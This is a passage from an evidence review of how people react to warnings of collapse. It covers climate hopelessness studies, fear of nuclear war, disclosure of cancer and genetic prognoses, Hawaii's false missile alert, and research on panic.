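| First group: hopelessness | −0.30 | −0.23 | 0.02 |
| First group: worry | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Second group: hopelessness about own future | −0.42 | −0.45 | 0.14 |
| Second group: hopelessness about the world | −0.33 | −0.22 | 0.19 |
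| Second group: worry about own life | −0.19 | −0.05 | 0.44 |
| Second group: worry about the world | −0.17 | −0.13 | 0.59 |

Hopeless people were less happy in both groups, and worried people were much more active. In the first group, worried people were as happy as anyone else. Saalwirth concludes that worry has no connection with wellbeing, but in the second group, three of the four correlations between them are negative and too large to be explained by chance. Saalwirth left the links between worry and wellbeing out of the final model and took its good fit to the data as support for the conclusion. A model can fit well even if it omits a few weak links, so it would be safer to say that worry either goes with slightly lower wellbeing or has no connection with it.

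Hopelessness about one's own future had the strongest link with unhappiness. On a scale from 1 to 7, people averaged 3.2 for hopelessness about the world but only 2.4 for hopelessness about themselves. Many evidently think that things will go badly in general but that they themselves will be all right. A warning that society will collapse within the hearer's lifetime contradicts this belief, because it implies that the collapse will affect her too.

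There are two reasons for caution. Saalwirth recruited through mailing lists and social media, which may have attracted people with strong feelings about the subject. The statements about hopelessness came from a scale that clinicians use with depressed and suicidal patients. Saalwirth adapted them to climate change, but a depressed person might still agree with them because he feels hopeless about everything.

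### Do people who lose hope stop trying?

Saalwirth expected people who felt hopeless to do less for the environment, but they did as much as others or slightly more. *Unstoppable climate change?* (Mayer and Smith, 2019) found a different result in a much larger sample, using two international surveys of over 50,000 people in 48 nations. People who saw climate change as dangerous were more likely to have changed their behaviour and to be willing to pay to address it. Those who thought it unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour or to be willing to pay, and this belief also altered the link between seeing danger and acting on it.

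The difference may come from who was in the samples. Hopeless Germans also tended to be worried, and worried people are more likely to act. In a general population, some of the people who agree that "climate change is unstoppable" will never have cared about it and will find the idea convenient. Mayer and Smith's survey is better evidence about the general public, but it can't show whether a concerned person would do less after somebody persuaded her that the cause was lost, or would carry on out of habit or a sense of duty.

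Interviews suggest that climate change leaves some people feeling powerless and moves others to act. Soutar and Wand (2022), in *Understanding the Spectrum of Anxiety Responses to Climate Change*, reviewed 15 studies that let people describe their feelings in their own words. People in Europe, North America, Australia and Tuvalu said they felt powerless and overwhelmed. Some South Australian grape growers distrusted extreme projections, and one said that if they came true "we're finished anyway". Climate activists described action as the cure for despair. One activist had got past a feeling of crisis and now barely thought about climate change, though it remained in the background of daily life.

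Taking action on climate change may make people feel worse about the climate but better in general. For *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action*, Thompson, Curtin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 people in Britain aged 16 to 35, 151 of whom called themselves environmental activists or volunteers. Six months later, the activists and volunteers were more distressed about climate change than people from the general population who had been equally distressed at the start. But they had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety, higher wellbeing and more hope. After a year, their wellbeing was still higher than the comparison group's, and they reported less upset and less disruption to their daily lives from climate change.

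If these results are right, distress about climate change is a poor measure of whether someone's life is going badly. Company may explain some of the benefit, since the activists and volunteers also felt more connected to other people at six months. One described dread and anger gradually giving way to shared light-heartedness.

But these people were already active when the study began, so it's hard to see why their wellbeing should have risen so sharply in that particular half-year. Only 127 of the 241 answered the last survey, and those who had burned out may have been the likeliest to drop out. Thompson and colleagues also studied people who had chosen to act, not people who had just received a warning. The nearest they came to the latter was a participant from the general population who used to want to do more for the environment. That changed after hearing about 1.5 degrees of warming,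 which the participant took to be the point at which things "started to go downhill". (It is a limit that governments agreed to aim for, and every further tenth of a degree still matters.)

### Which came first

In the best-known survey of young people's feelings about climate change, Hickman and colleagues (2021) questioned people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries and found that about 60% were very or extremely worried. Many studies have since connected climate anxiety with poor mental health. *The direct and indirect effects of climate anxiety on psychological distress* (Boutros, Abou Rjeily and colleagues, 2026) reports the same connection among 2,844 people in Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon and Palestine. People with more climate anxiety also had less hope, but this accounted for very little of their distress.

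Boutros and colleagues cite an Australian study of 18,800 people in which 38% of those with very high climate anxiety had raised psychological distress, compared with 22% of those with no concern about the climate. They also cite a recent meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier ones, in which younger adults, women and people high in neuroticism were more prone to climate anxiety. Estimates of how common climate anxiety is range from about 2% in Canada to 71% in Iraq in the studies they list, so the researchers were probably measuring different things.

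Figures like the Australian ones could arise even if climate anxiety harmed nobody. Suppose that 20 people in a hundred are depressed, and that half of them expect disaster because depression makes everything look bleak. Of the other 80, a quarter expect it. Then 10 of the 30 people who expect disaster are depressed (33%), compared with 10 of the 70 who don't (14%), even though expecting disaster has made no one depressed.

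Misery and pessimism about society may also share a cause. Losing a job, for instance, could lead to both. Researchers sometimes measure nearly the same thing twice, because questionnaires about climate anxiety often ask about lost sleep or panic, which are also symptoms of an anxiety disorder.

Researchers can ask people about the threat first and measure their mental health later, while allowing for how they were beforehand. Major-Smith, Halstead and Major-Smith (2025), in *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?*, did this with a study that has followed children born around Bristol in the early 1990s. At about thirty, participants rated their concern about climate change, and a year or two later they answered questionnaires on depression, anxiety and wellbeing. The researchers published their plan before they saw the results, and adjusted for earlier mental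 health, personality, income and many other factors.

The researchers found almost no effect. Even before adjustment, average depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 30, were 8.3 for people with little or no concern, 8.0 for the somewhat concerned and 8.6 for the very concerned. The study could have missed a difference of less than about 1.5 points. Only about 420 of the 5,146 participants had answered everything, and the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically.

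The Bristol results also bear on Saalwirth's. Very concerned people who doubted that their own efforts matter were no more depressed than those who thought they helped, with predicted depression scores of 8.5 and 8.6. If helplessness were the cause of harm, the doubters should have been more depressed. But doubting that one's own recycling will change the climate is much milder than expecting civilisation to fall. So is being "very concerned", as 40% of the sample were. Major-Smith and colleagues stress that their findings may not apply to severe climate anxiety. They add that Bristol is an unusually green city, where worried people can easily find others who share their concern.

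Other studies that followed people over time had mixed results. Major-Smith and colleagues describe one from eleven European countries in which climate worry had a small link with later anxiety but little with depression or poor sleep. The British participants in that study showed little sign of any link. Saalwirth cites an Australian study in which adolescents whose worry stayed high over the years had higher rates of depression. Ordinary concern about climate change therefore seems to do adults little lasting harm on average. The evidence on teenagers is more troubling, and some of it is much older.

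### Finnish teenagers and the bomb

In the weeks before the Gulf War began in January 1991, 1,518 pupils at ten Finnish high schools filled in a questionnaire in class. One question asked how often they had feared a nuclear war in the past four weeks. In 1995, when the pupils were in their early twenties, Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues contacted those who had agreed to take part again. Their paper, *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (2004), analysed 626 of them, after excluding 23 who had used mental health services by the end of 1991.

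At the follow-up, participants completed the General Health Questionnaire, which screens for common disorders such as anxiety and depression. A score of 5 or more counted as a probable disorder.

| Fear of nuclear war in 1990–91 | People | Probable disorder in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 262 | 24% |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 32% |
| Once a week or more | 141 | 42% |

After adjustment for general anxiety and for how people deal with stress, the odds of a probable disorder were still about twice as high among people who had been afraid at least weekly as among those who had never been afraid. For people who had been afraid less often, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

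If the fear itself caused the whole difference, roughly one in six of the frequently frightened teenagers would otherwise have been well. Their fear of a war that never came would have done them serious harm that lasted beyond the end of the Cold War. The earlier example of a woman who hears a warning assumed that her dread halves each year, which might be much too optimistic for a minority of teenagers.

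But the fear may have been an early sign of mental illness rather than a cause of it. The pupils with the highest general anxiety had about four and a half times the odds of a later disorder compared with those with the lowest, a much stronger association than the one for fear of nuclear war. Sixteen-year-olds who are prone to anxiety will find something to worry about, and in the winter of 1990 the threat of war was in the newspapers. Poikolainen and colleagues adjusted for general anxiety, but a questionnaire measures it imperfectly, so some of its effect could still be mistaken for an effect of fearing war. They also didn't give the General Health Questionnaire at the start, so they couldn't compare each pupil's score before and after. They leave open whether the fear causes mental illness or only indicates a vulnerability to it.

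This is still among the best evidence that fear of a global catastrophe might do lasting damage, because most studies of nuclear fear question people only once. *Fear of war and mental health in Germany* (Hajek, Kretzler and König, 2022) surveyed 3,091 adults three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were more likely to have probable depression, but the link was about as strong for fear of conventional war. If the thought of global annihilation were especially depressing, one would expect a stronger link for nuclear war.

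### Believing it and being told

Even a perfect study of people who expect disaster would not show how warnings affect people, because people can expect disaster without having heard a warning, and many who hear one don't believe it. Some people base the expectation on scripture, and others reach it through their own reasoning. In one study that Soutar and Wand reviewed, South Korean students connected climate change with doomsday scenes they had come across in the media.

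Pollsters usually ask people what they believe but not where they got the belief. A 2022 survey of Czech university students did include a question about news habits, and *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* reports only a weak link between their fear of nuclear war and how often they followed news of the fighting in Ukraine. News may have little to do with such fear, or some frightened students may have stopped following it.

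The same problem could hide harm in other surveys. Someone who was miserable for a month after hearing a forecast, and then decided never to think about it again, might now tell a pollster that she isn't concerned. Researchers would then count her bad month among those of unconcerned people.

Ross's Canadian survey comes closer than the others to measuring a response to a particular warning. In July 2025 the environmentalist David Suzuki, whom most Canadians know and many trust, told the news site iPolitics that the fight against climate change was lost. By the end of the summer, 18% of Canadians recalled the headline that it was too late. Of those who had come across it, 54% had discussed it with others, and the most common reactions were frustration, helplessness and anxiety.

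Critics of doomism would predict these feelings. But the survey didn't record how the same people felt in June, and people remember upsetting headlines more easily than others. The discussions may have helped if they made people feel less alone in their fear, or they may have spread the helplessness to friends who had never seen the headline.

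## What happens to patients who are given a grim prognosis

Doctors give patients credible forecasts of decline and death every day, and they record when they do. Researchers can therefore compare patients' moods before and after the news, and in one trial they randomly chose who would hear it. Doctors have also been debating for much longer than climate scientists whether bad news is itself harmful.

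### How doctors stopped hiding cancer

In its first code of ethics, in 1847, the American Medical Association warned doctors that their words or manner could shorten a sick person's life, and told them to avoid anything that might lower a patient's spirits. A century later, most doctors still took this to mean that they should not tell patients they had cancer. In Donald Oken's 1961 survey, 90% of doctors at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell them. When Dennis Novack and colleagues repeated the questionnaire at another American hospital in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. By then treatments had improved, and the courts had recognised a right to informed consent.

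The law kept an exception called "therapeutic privilege", which let a doctor withhold information that she thought would seriously harm the patient. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), an American appeals court accepted the exception but ruled that doctors could not use it merely because the news might lead a patient to refuse treatment. Sommer's plan to keep quiet about an unstoppable asteroid would extend therapeutic privilege to a whole country. But a doctor has met her patient and can judge how he would take the news, whereas Sommer would have to make one decision for everybody.

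Doctors now tell patients what disease they have more readily than how long they have left. In a national American survey, only 43% of cancer specialists said they usually or always discussed life expectancy. According to *Discussions of Life Expectancy and Changes in Illness Understanding*, many hold back because they worry about making patients needlessly hopeless or upset. Critics of collapse warnings have the same worry about the people who hear them. The paper cites a study in which 69% of patients with advanced lung cancer and 81% of those with advanced colorectal cancer wrongly believed that their chemotherapy was meant to cure them.

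### A blood test for Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease slowly damages a person's movement, thinking and mood, usually from middle age, and no treatment stops it. Each child of a parent with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene that causes it. Since the 1980s, healthy people have been able to find out whether they are likely to carry that gene. A bad result resembles a forecast of collapse in that the person can't prevent the disaster and may live twenty ordinary years before it begins.

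Before the test existed, most people at risk said they would want it, but fewer than one in five in Britain and Canada took it once it was available. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, advises referring people who ask for the test to clinics with expertise in genetic counselling.

Wiggins and colleagues (1992) followed 135 people in the Canadian Huntington's disease testing programme for a year. People who learned that they probably had the gene were no more distressed afterwards than before, and their distress and depression fell slightly over the year. Those who learned that they probably didn't have it felt better. People who learned nothing new, because the test was inconclusive or they had decided against it, were more depressed after a year than those who had received bad news.

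For someone who already knows she has a 50% chance of the disease, a bad answer may be easier to live with than no answer. But Timman and colleagues, who followed Dutch patients for longer, found that those who dropped out had been more distressed before the test than those who stayed. Studies that lose these patients probably underestimate the harm of bad news.

Doctors worried most about suicide. In *A Worldwide Assessment of the Frequency of Suicide*, Almqvist and colleagues (1999) used questionnaires to collect results from testing centres around the world for 4,527 people. After the test, 44 of them (0.97%) had killed themselves, attempted suicide or been hospitalised for psychiatric reasons. Five of the 44 had killed themselves, and all five already had signs of the disease.

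The disease itself may explain those deaths. Alothman, Marshall and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of mortality from suicide in patients with Huntington’s disease is increased*, used English health records and found that people with Huntington's had about nine times the odds of dying by suicide as people without it. But 13 of the 44 people in the worldwide survey had no symptoms and reached a crisis within a year of the test, and 11 of those 13 had received bad news. If the result made no difference, only about half of them would be expected to have received bad news. The news therefore seems to have tipped a few of the more than four thousand people into crisis. People who were unemployed or had a recent psychiatric history were at higher risk.

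Most of this research covers only people who wanted to know their prognosis. *Characterization of a Large Group of Individuals with Huntington Disease* allows a comparison, because the researchers also had genetic results for relatives who had never sought a test. The researchers scored everyone from 0 to 44 on how often they had behavioural symptoms, such as low mood, anxiety and irritability.

| Relatives of people with Huntington's | Had sought a test | Had not |
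|---|---|---|
| Have the gene | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| Do not have the gene | 4.9 | 4.5 |

Among people who had sought a test, those with the gene had more symptoms than those without it. Early effects of the disease, rather than the news, probably explain most of this gap, because carriers who had never sought a test had nearly as many symptoms as those who had. However, people who seek tests may differ in other ways from those who don't.

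### A random draw for Alzheimer's risk

In *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease*, Green, Roberts and colleagues (2009) recruited 162 healthy adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's. They randomly chose 111 to learn whether they had ε4, a variant of the APOE gene that raises the risk of the disease without making it certain. The other 51 saw only the general risk for people with such a parent.

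| Average score (higher is worse) | No result | Learned they had ε4 | Learned they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0–63), after six weeks | 4.4 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Anxiety, after a year | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Depression (0–60), after six weeks | 9.3 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Depression, after a year | 8.0 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| Distress about the test (0–75), after six weeks | 6.7 | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| Distress about the test, after a year | 7.7 | 8.5 | 5.1 |

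Green and colleagues treated a gap of five points as big enough to matter. On anxiety and depression, people with ε4 always averaged within one point of the group with no result, and the trial was large enough to rule out a gap of five. At six weeks, people with ε4 were somewhat more distressed about the test, and the trial could not rule out a five-point gap. They were also more likely to say that learning their result had affected them badly, but no less likely than the others to say they would take the test again.

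Not knowing also left some people dissatisfied. Of those who received no result, 16% dropped out of the study, compared with 5% of those who learned theirs.

The volunteers were unusually well placed to hear bad news. The researchers turned away anyone with high scores for anxiety or depression, and everyone attended a 90-minute class and met a genetic counsellor. Of the 301 people who did the first telephone interview, only 162 were randomised. Participants' anxiety and depression beforehand strongly predicted their levels afterwards, so we can learn little from the trial about the people most likely to take a forecast badly.

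An earlier study found more distress, though it lessened over time. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer’s disease biomarkers*, a systematic review, describes work by Romero and colleagues, who simply asked people how they felt about their APOE result. Eight of the 27 people with ε4 felt depressed after one month, five after four months and four after ten months. None of those without it did. The review also covers interviews in which four of 17 people with ε4 said they were relieved because their risk was lower than they had feared. A forecast of collapse could also relieve someone who had already assumed the worst.

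Measuring only mood can miss other harms. *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer’s Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals* reports that learning an APOE result had little effect on depression or anxiety, but made people rate their own memory lower and do worse on memory tests. If that holds up, a forecast of decline can make some of that decline happen sooner. A depression questionnaire would also miss a similar loss of confidence in someone who expects collapse, such as doubt about her ability to run a business.

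But bad news did not make people in the Alzheimer's trial passive. *Health Behavior Changes After Genetic Risk Assessment for Alzheimer Disease* (Chao, Roberts and colleagues, 2008) found that people with ε4 were more likely than those without it to change their health habits, though there was no proven way to prevent the disease. They were also more likely to plan to buy long-term care insurance. The insurance is a clear gain from knowing, but a change such as taking an unproven vitamin might be a waste of money.

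### Talking to people who are dying

Coping with Cancer, an American research project, followed patients whose cancer had spread and kept growing despite chemotherapy. Interviewers asked 332 patients who later died whether they had talked with a doctor about the care they would want if they were dying, and 37% had. The researchers expected these patients to be more distressed. Major depression was more common among them (8.3%, compared with 5.8% of the others), but the difference could easily be due to chance. So few patients were depressed that the estimate is very rough. After adjustment, the odds of depression for patients who had talked with a doctor could be anywhere from half to more than three times the odds for the others.

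Their last week was quite different, however.

| In the last week of life | Had talked about care | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 1.6% | 11.0% |
| Resuscitation | 0.8% | 6.7% |
| In intensive care | 4.1% | 12.4% |
| In hospice care for more than a week | 65.6% | 44.5% |

Carers rated the patient's last week at 6.4 out of 10 if it involved no aggressive treatment, and at 4.6 if it involved three or more kinds. About six months after the death, carers of patients who had received aggressive treatment had roughly three times the odds of major depression. If the conversation led to gentler care, it also did the carers a lot of good. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign patients to have the conversation, and those who already wanted gentler care may have been the ones who brought up the subject.

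*The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, a systematic review, includes a 2015 study from the same project that asked about life expectancy rather than care. In that study, Enzinger and colleagues found that 71% of 590 patients would want their doctor to tell them how long they had to live, if the doctor knew. In Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero's survey, 88% of Germans did not want to know when they would die. People may be more likely to want a date once death is close enough to affect what they do next month. The patients were also imagining a doctor's estimate rather than certain knowledge.

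Only 18% of the patients remembered being given an estimate of how long they would live. Half of all patients were willing to guess, and their typical guess was 12 months if they remembered an estimate and 48 months if they didn't. In fact, half of the patients died within about five and a half months. Those who remembered an estimate were sadder, but after the researchers adjusted for age, type of cancer, how well patients could function and other differences, the gap shrank enough that it could be due to chance.

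Patients in other countries may react differently. *Accurate prognostic awareness is associated with increased emotional distress in Latino patients* reports a Chilean survey of 201 people with advanced cancer. About half knew that their cancer was incurable, and they were more distressed and depressed than the rest, even after adjustment for other factors. The researchers questioned everyone only once, so the difference could arise because knowing causes distress or because depressed patients are quicker to conclude that they can't get better.

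How people handle the news may matter more than whether they understand it. In *Coping and Perception of Prognosis in Patients With Indolent Non-Hodgkin's Lymphoma*, patients with a slow-growing cancer who coped better emotionally with their prognosis had less anxiety and depression, but how accurately they understood it made no clear difference. The first finding is partly circular, since someone who is anxious about her prognosis is unlikely to score well on coping with it. The second is more interesting because it gives no support to the idea that patients feel better when they misunderstand their prognosis.

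Trials that train doctors to hold these conversations avoid the problem of who starts them. *The Serious Illness Care Program in Oncology* (Karim, Levine and Simon, 2022) describes an American programme that led to more and earlier conversations about what patients wanted from the time they had. In a trial that randomly assigned groups of clinicians to the programme, patients with advanced cancer became less anxious and depressed. The programme did not improve the trial's two main outcomes, which were whether patients received the care they wanted and how peaceful they felt near the end of life.

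A German trial with 171 patients, described in *Communication with patients with limited prognosis*, found no difference in distress, mood or quality of life between the group meant to discuss prognosis with staff and the comparison group. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even the first group rarely had those discussions. Some patients with advanced lung cancer still felt healthy and did not seem ready to hear their prognosis. A review of such trials, *Prognostic understanding interventions in patients with advanced cancer*, found some of the most promising results where staff first checked whether a patient was ready to discuss prognosis. Nobody can check this for each newspaper reader before publishing a warning of collapse.

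### The first weeks after a diagnosis

Much larger studies of the period immediately after a cancer diagnosis suggest that bad news is more harmful than the evidence so far would indicate. *Suicide and cardiovascular death after a cancer diagnosis* (Fang and colleagues, 2012) used records on just over six million Swedes. In the first week after a diagnosis, patients were 12.6 times as likely to die by suicide as people without cancer, and 5.6 times as likely to die of heart disease, a stroke or a similar cause. Over the first year, their risk of suicide was 3.1 times as high. Both risks fell quickly and were highest for cancers with a poor prognosis.

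Suicide in the first week was still very rare, with 29 deaths, or about one patient in 20,000 based on the rates Fang and colleagues report. Cardiovascular deaths were much more common, at about one in 450, but they are harder to attribute to the news. A tumour can cause blood clots, and some people learn they have cancer because they are already in hospital and very ill. Fang and colleagues also compared patients with themselves at other times, which rules out lasting differences such as a bad diet but not a sudden illness around the time of diagnosis. The increase also looks smaller over a longer period. *Incidence of and mortality risk from cardiovascular diseases after a cancer diagnosis* reports a pooled estimate from two studies in which cardiovascular death was 1.89 times as likely in the first year.

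*Suicide risk following a new cancer diagnosis among Veterans* shows, from the records of 240,410 American veterans, how the risk of suicide declines over time after diagnosis.

| Time since diagnosis | Suicides per 100,000 people per year |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | 128.3 |
| 3 to 6 months | 78.7 |
| 6 to 12 months | 66.6 |
| 12 to 24 months | 44.1 |
| Veterans without cancer | 39.4 |

Pain, exhaustion and the effects of treatment could explain part of this. But patients are often no sicker in the week after a diagnosis than they were a month before it, so hearing the diagnosis probably caused much of the Swedish peak in suicides.

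These figures are compatible with the reassuring trials. A trial of 162 people who had passed a screening for depression could not detect a reaction that affects one person in 20,000, and so rare a reaction would barely change an average anyway. Doctors can reasonably accept such a risk and watch the patients most likely to react badly. A public warning may reach tens of millions of people with nobody watching how they react, so even a far rarer reaction could affect many of them.

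### Getting used to a loss

People often adapt to bad news and bad luck better than others expect. When researchers repeatedly asked kidney patients on dialysis about their mood, they found little evidence that the patients were less happy than healthy people, a result healthy people had failed to predict. But people who become severely disabled recover only some of their wellbeing. Peeters, Smith and colleagues found that newly disabled patients expected their wellbeing to improve considerably but then reported little improvement.

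Adaptation may also depend on giving up hope. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) followed people who had just had a colostomy or a similar operation, after which the bowel empties into a bag through an opening in the abdomen. Surgeons might later reverse the operation for 41 of them, but it was permanent for the other 30.

| | One week after leaving hospital | After six months |
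|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (1–7), reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Life satisfaction (1–7), permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Quality of life (0–10), reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |
| Quality of life (0–10), permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |

Both groups had the same disability and similar trouble with it, but only the people with no prospect of recovery became happier. Smith and colleagues suggest that accepting a loss hurts at first, so people put it off while they have an alternative. Those who expect to recover may also keep comparing their life with the one they hope to get back.

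By the last survey, however, 13 people in the reversible group had already had the operation that restored their bowels. The researchers left out their later answers, so those who remained in that group were still waiting, and some may have been unhappy because of the delay. Only 33 people across both groups gave usable answers at both the start and the end.

Davidson and Kemp think that calling calamity inevitable makes people more anxious than describing a risk they can reduce. If the finding about colostomy patients is right, it complicates the case for warnings that leave room for hope, because people might eventually live more comfortably with a certainty. But most speakers wouldn't want their listeners to feel comfortable if it meant they stopped trying to prevent the disaster.

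But the patients were adapting to a loss that had already happened. They could learn to change the stoma bag, find clothes that hid it and discover that they could still swim. Someone who expects collapse in 2040 can't adapt in this way yet, because her life in 2026 is the same as it was before she heard the warning. The hopeless Germans in Saalwirth's study were also less happy than others. Certainty may help people accept a loss they are living with but make a future loss harder to bear.

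The medical evidence does help estimate the harm from dread in the earlier model of a woman who hears that society will probably collapse. The model assumed that her dread halved every year and that she lost 0.4 years of good life to it. Among Romero's patients, the number who felt depressed halved in nine months, and the veterans' extra risk of suicide had fallen by more than half after three months. In the Alzheimer's trial, average anxiety and depression were close to normal by six weeks. For most adults, 0.4 years is therefore probably too high. If the woman lost 0.1 years instead, she would gain from hearing the warning once the probability of collapse passed 0.24, rather than 0.36. The bleaker version of the model, in which dread stays the same for ten years, may describe a few people well, but none of these studies supports it for the typical patient.

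### How far hearers resemble patients

Most of the patients in the genetic studies had asked to know, but a public warning also reaches people who would have said no. More than four fifths of people at risk of Huntington's decline testing. Averages from volunteers therefore probably make warnings look safer than they are. On the other hand, people can disbelieve a stranger's forecast far more easily than patients can dismiss a scan, and those who disbelieve it avoid most of the dread.

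Patients in the genetic studies also had counsellors. *CONNECT4 APOE* summarises a later trial in the Alzheimer's series in which a short brochure worked about as well as extensive counselling, so the counselling may matter less than expected. But a genetic counsellor still gave people their results. Someone who reads at midnight that we will all be dead by 2035 has nobody to ask what the number means, so people who hear collapse warnings are worse off in this respect.

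A forecast of collapse is less frightening than a patient's prognosis because it is about everyone, so people can suppose that they personally will be all right, as Saalwirth's respondents did. It is also less useful, because doctors have seen thousands of cases like the patient's, while nobody has a record of earlier global collapses to check the forecast against. A patient with six months to live can reasonably stop paying into a pension, but a woman who does so because of a doubtful forecast of collapse may be poor at seventy.

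Much of what dying people gain from being warned depends on the world continuing after them. In a national American survey, *Preparing for the End of Life*, patients, families and doctors agreed that it was important to put one's finances in order, name someone to make decisions and write down which treatments one wanted. These preparations depend on relatives and on working banks and hospitals. A father with cancer can also take comfort in knowing that his daughter will be safe. If he expected collapse, he would fear for her as much as for himself. If Scheffler is right about how much our projects depend on a future, this difference could make a warning of collapse harder to bear than a personal prognosis.

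Sharing a fate has some advantages. Nobody has to ask "why me?", and a couple who both expect collapse can plan for it together, while a dying woman knows that her husband will have to carry on without her. But this comfort requires other people to share the belief. A cancer patient's friends bring food and don't dispute the diagnosis. Someone who expects society to fail could be lonelier, because her friends may think she has joined a cult and her employer still expects her at work.

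A cancer patient also has symptoms that remind her of her prognosis and usually get worse over time. Most people who hear a collapse warning see no change around them from day to day, which should help them forget it. But they may hear a new warning in the news every few weeks, and each one could bring back some of the fear, whereas people who take a genetic test normally get the result once.

Perhaps the most important difference is what people knew beforehand. The volunteers for the Huntington's and Alzheimer's tests had a parent with the disease, so they had lived with the possibility for years, and the test gave them an answer or at least a better estimate. A warning of collapse often reaches someone who rarely thought about 2040 and leaves her with a 60% chance of disaster and no way to know the outcome until then. She is like a person who has just learned that her father has Huntington's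 and has not been tested herself. In the Canadian study, the people who never got an answer did worst. Studies of genetic testing are therefore little evidence of how people react when they first hear that they are in danger. A cancer diagnosis is a closer comparison because it often surprises people, and the risk after one was greatest in the first week. The shock should be smaller for hearers who already expected disaster.

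## How people behaved after real alarms, prophecies and reassurances

Sometimes a whole population hears that it is about to die, or that it has nothing to fear. People take such messages more seriously than a paragraph in a paid survey, and may quit a job or sleep in the car because of them. Everyone in the area usually hears at once, so researchers rarely have a similar group that heard nothing. Instead, they have to compare people's behavior before and after the message, or compare believers with people who were never likely to believe.

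### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

On the morning of Saturday 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii showed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile that ended "This is not a drill." The state's emergency agency was running a drill, and the employee who sent the alert had mistaken the drill for a real attack. The agency took 38 minutes to correct it. Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019) explain in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* that nobody else had to approve the alert, and that the agency's plans for the exercise included no procedure for an all-clear.

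DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019), in *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, asked residents what they had done in that time. Most had not gone straight to shelter. According to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, they checked the news and social media and looked at what other people were doing. About 16% saw and passed on a tweet from Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of Congress for Hawaii, saying the alert was a mistake. Some people described feeling fatalistic during the alert, and some had symptoms of traumatic stress afterwards. DeYoung and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and email, so these answers can't show how common either reaction was. People who spend their mornings online were also more likely to find both the correction and the survey.

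Murthy and colleagues sorted 14,530 tweets from that morning by theme. In the first 38 minutes, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, asked whether it was real and said they were frightened. In the 38 minutes after the correction, many criticized the authorities. Some asked how they could trust the next alert, and others complained that they did not know how to take shelter from a missile. In Witte's terms, the alert described an enormous threat and gave advice that hardly anyone knew how to follow.

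The psychologists Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver tried to measure how long the fear lasted after Hawaii's false missile alert. They analysed 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people, from six weeks before the alert to 18 days after it (University of California, Irvine, *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert*). The share of tweets containing an anxious word, such as "afraid" or "worried", had been around 3% for weeks. It jumped to about 8% on the day of the alert and took two days to settle (Warren, 2019, *Hawaiian tweeters displayed heightened anxiety for days after false missile alert*).

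People whose tweets had contained no anxious words in the weeks before the alert took 41 hours to settle, and even then they used more anxious words than before. Those who had used some took 23 hours. A small group who had used many used fewer after the alert, and Jones and Silver suggest this may be because they had realised how much worse things could be. Another explanation is that people with unusually high or low scores tend to score closer to the average next time, and those who started with no anxious words could not have used fewer.

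The two-day figure for the whole sample doesn't have this problem, but it has another. Someone who tweets on Sunday about how scared everybody was on Saturday may no longer be scared.

A few people may have suffered worse than anxiety. *Hawaii Man Sues State, Claims False Missile Alert Caused Heart Attack* (Corbett, 2018) describes one man's lawsuit. The alert could have caused his heart attack, given that cardiovascular deaths rose sharply among Swedes in the week after a cancer diagnosis. But at the usual American rate, nine or ten people in a state of 1.4 million have a heart attack on any given day, so the timing alone doesn't show that the alert caused his.

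Two days of anxiety is far less than the ten years of constant dread in the bleaker version of the earlier model. But nobody can give people warned of a collapse in 2040 an all-clear like the one people in Hawaii got from the agency that had frightened them, and even in Hawaii some people still weren't sure whether to believe the corrections.

### Do warnings cause panic?

Officials often hold back bad news because they expect the public to panic. *Panic* (Clarke, 2002) gives the example of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, when the utility's representatives did not tell even government officials how serious it was. Sommer similarly feared that people would overreact to news of an asteroid.

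Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, says most writers use "panic" to mean either extreme and groundless fear or flight in which people abandon their ordinary obligations, such as parents who leave their children behind. Many people in Hawaii were afraid, but their fear was hardly groundless given what they had been told. Sociologists have looked for decades for cases of people abandoning their obligations to flee, and have found very few.

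Press reports greatly exaggerated the panic that followed two famous broadcasts. In 1938, an American radio play presented a Martian invasion as live news, and the psychologist Hadley Cantril wrote a well-known book about the resulting panic. Quarantelli points out that only 12% of the audience gave the broadcast even remote credence, and that Cantril relied on press accounts of people fleeing. In Sweden, a station broadcast a fictitious report of a nuclear accident, and within an hour other media were describing widespread panic. A survey of the audience found that fewer than 10% had believed the report and fewer than 1% had acted on it, none of them by fleeing.

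These broadcasts are better evidence that people disbelieve alarming news than that believers stay calm. Better evidence of calm comes from people who could see the danger. In 1977, 165 people died in a fire at a supper club in Kentucky. About 1,200 people were in the room where staff told customers to leave, and most lined up quietly at the exits until smoke and flames came in. Some then screamed and pushed, but Clarke thinks that panic probably caused none of the deaths, and that more people would have lived if they had felt some urgency sooner. Quarantelli told Clarke that in nearly 700 field studies his research centre had found only "a very few marginal instances" of panic. Clarke concedes that nobody has done the full survey of disasters needed to measure how often people panic.

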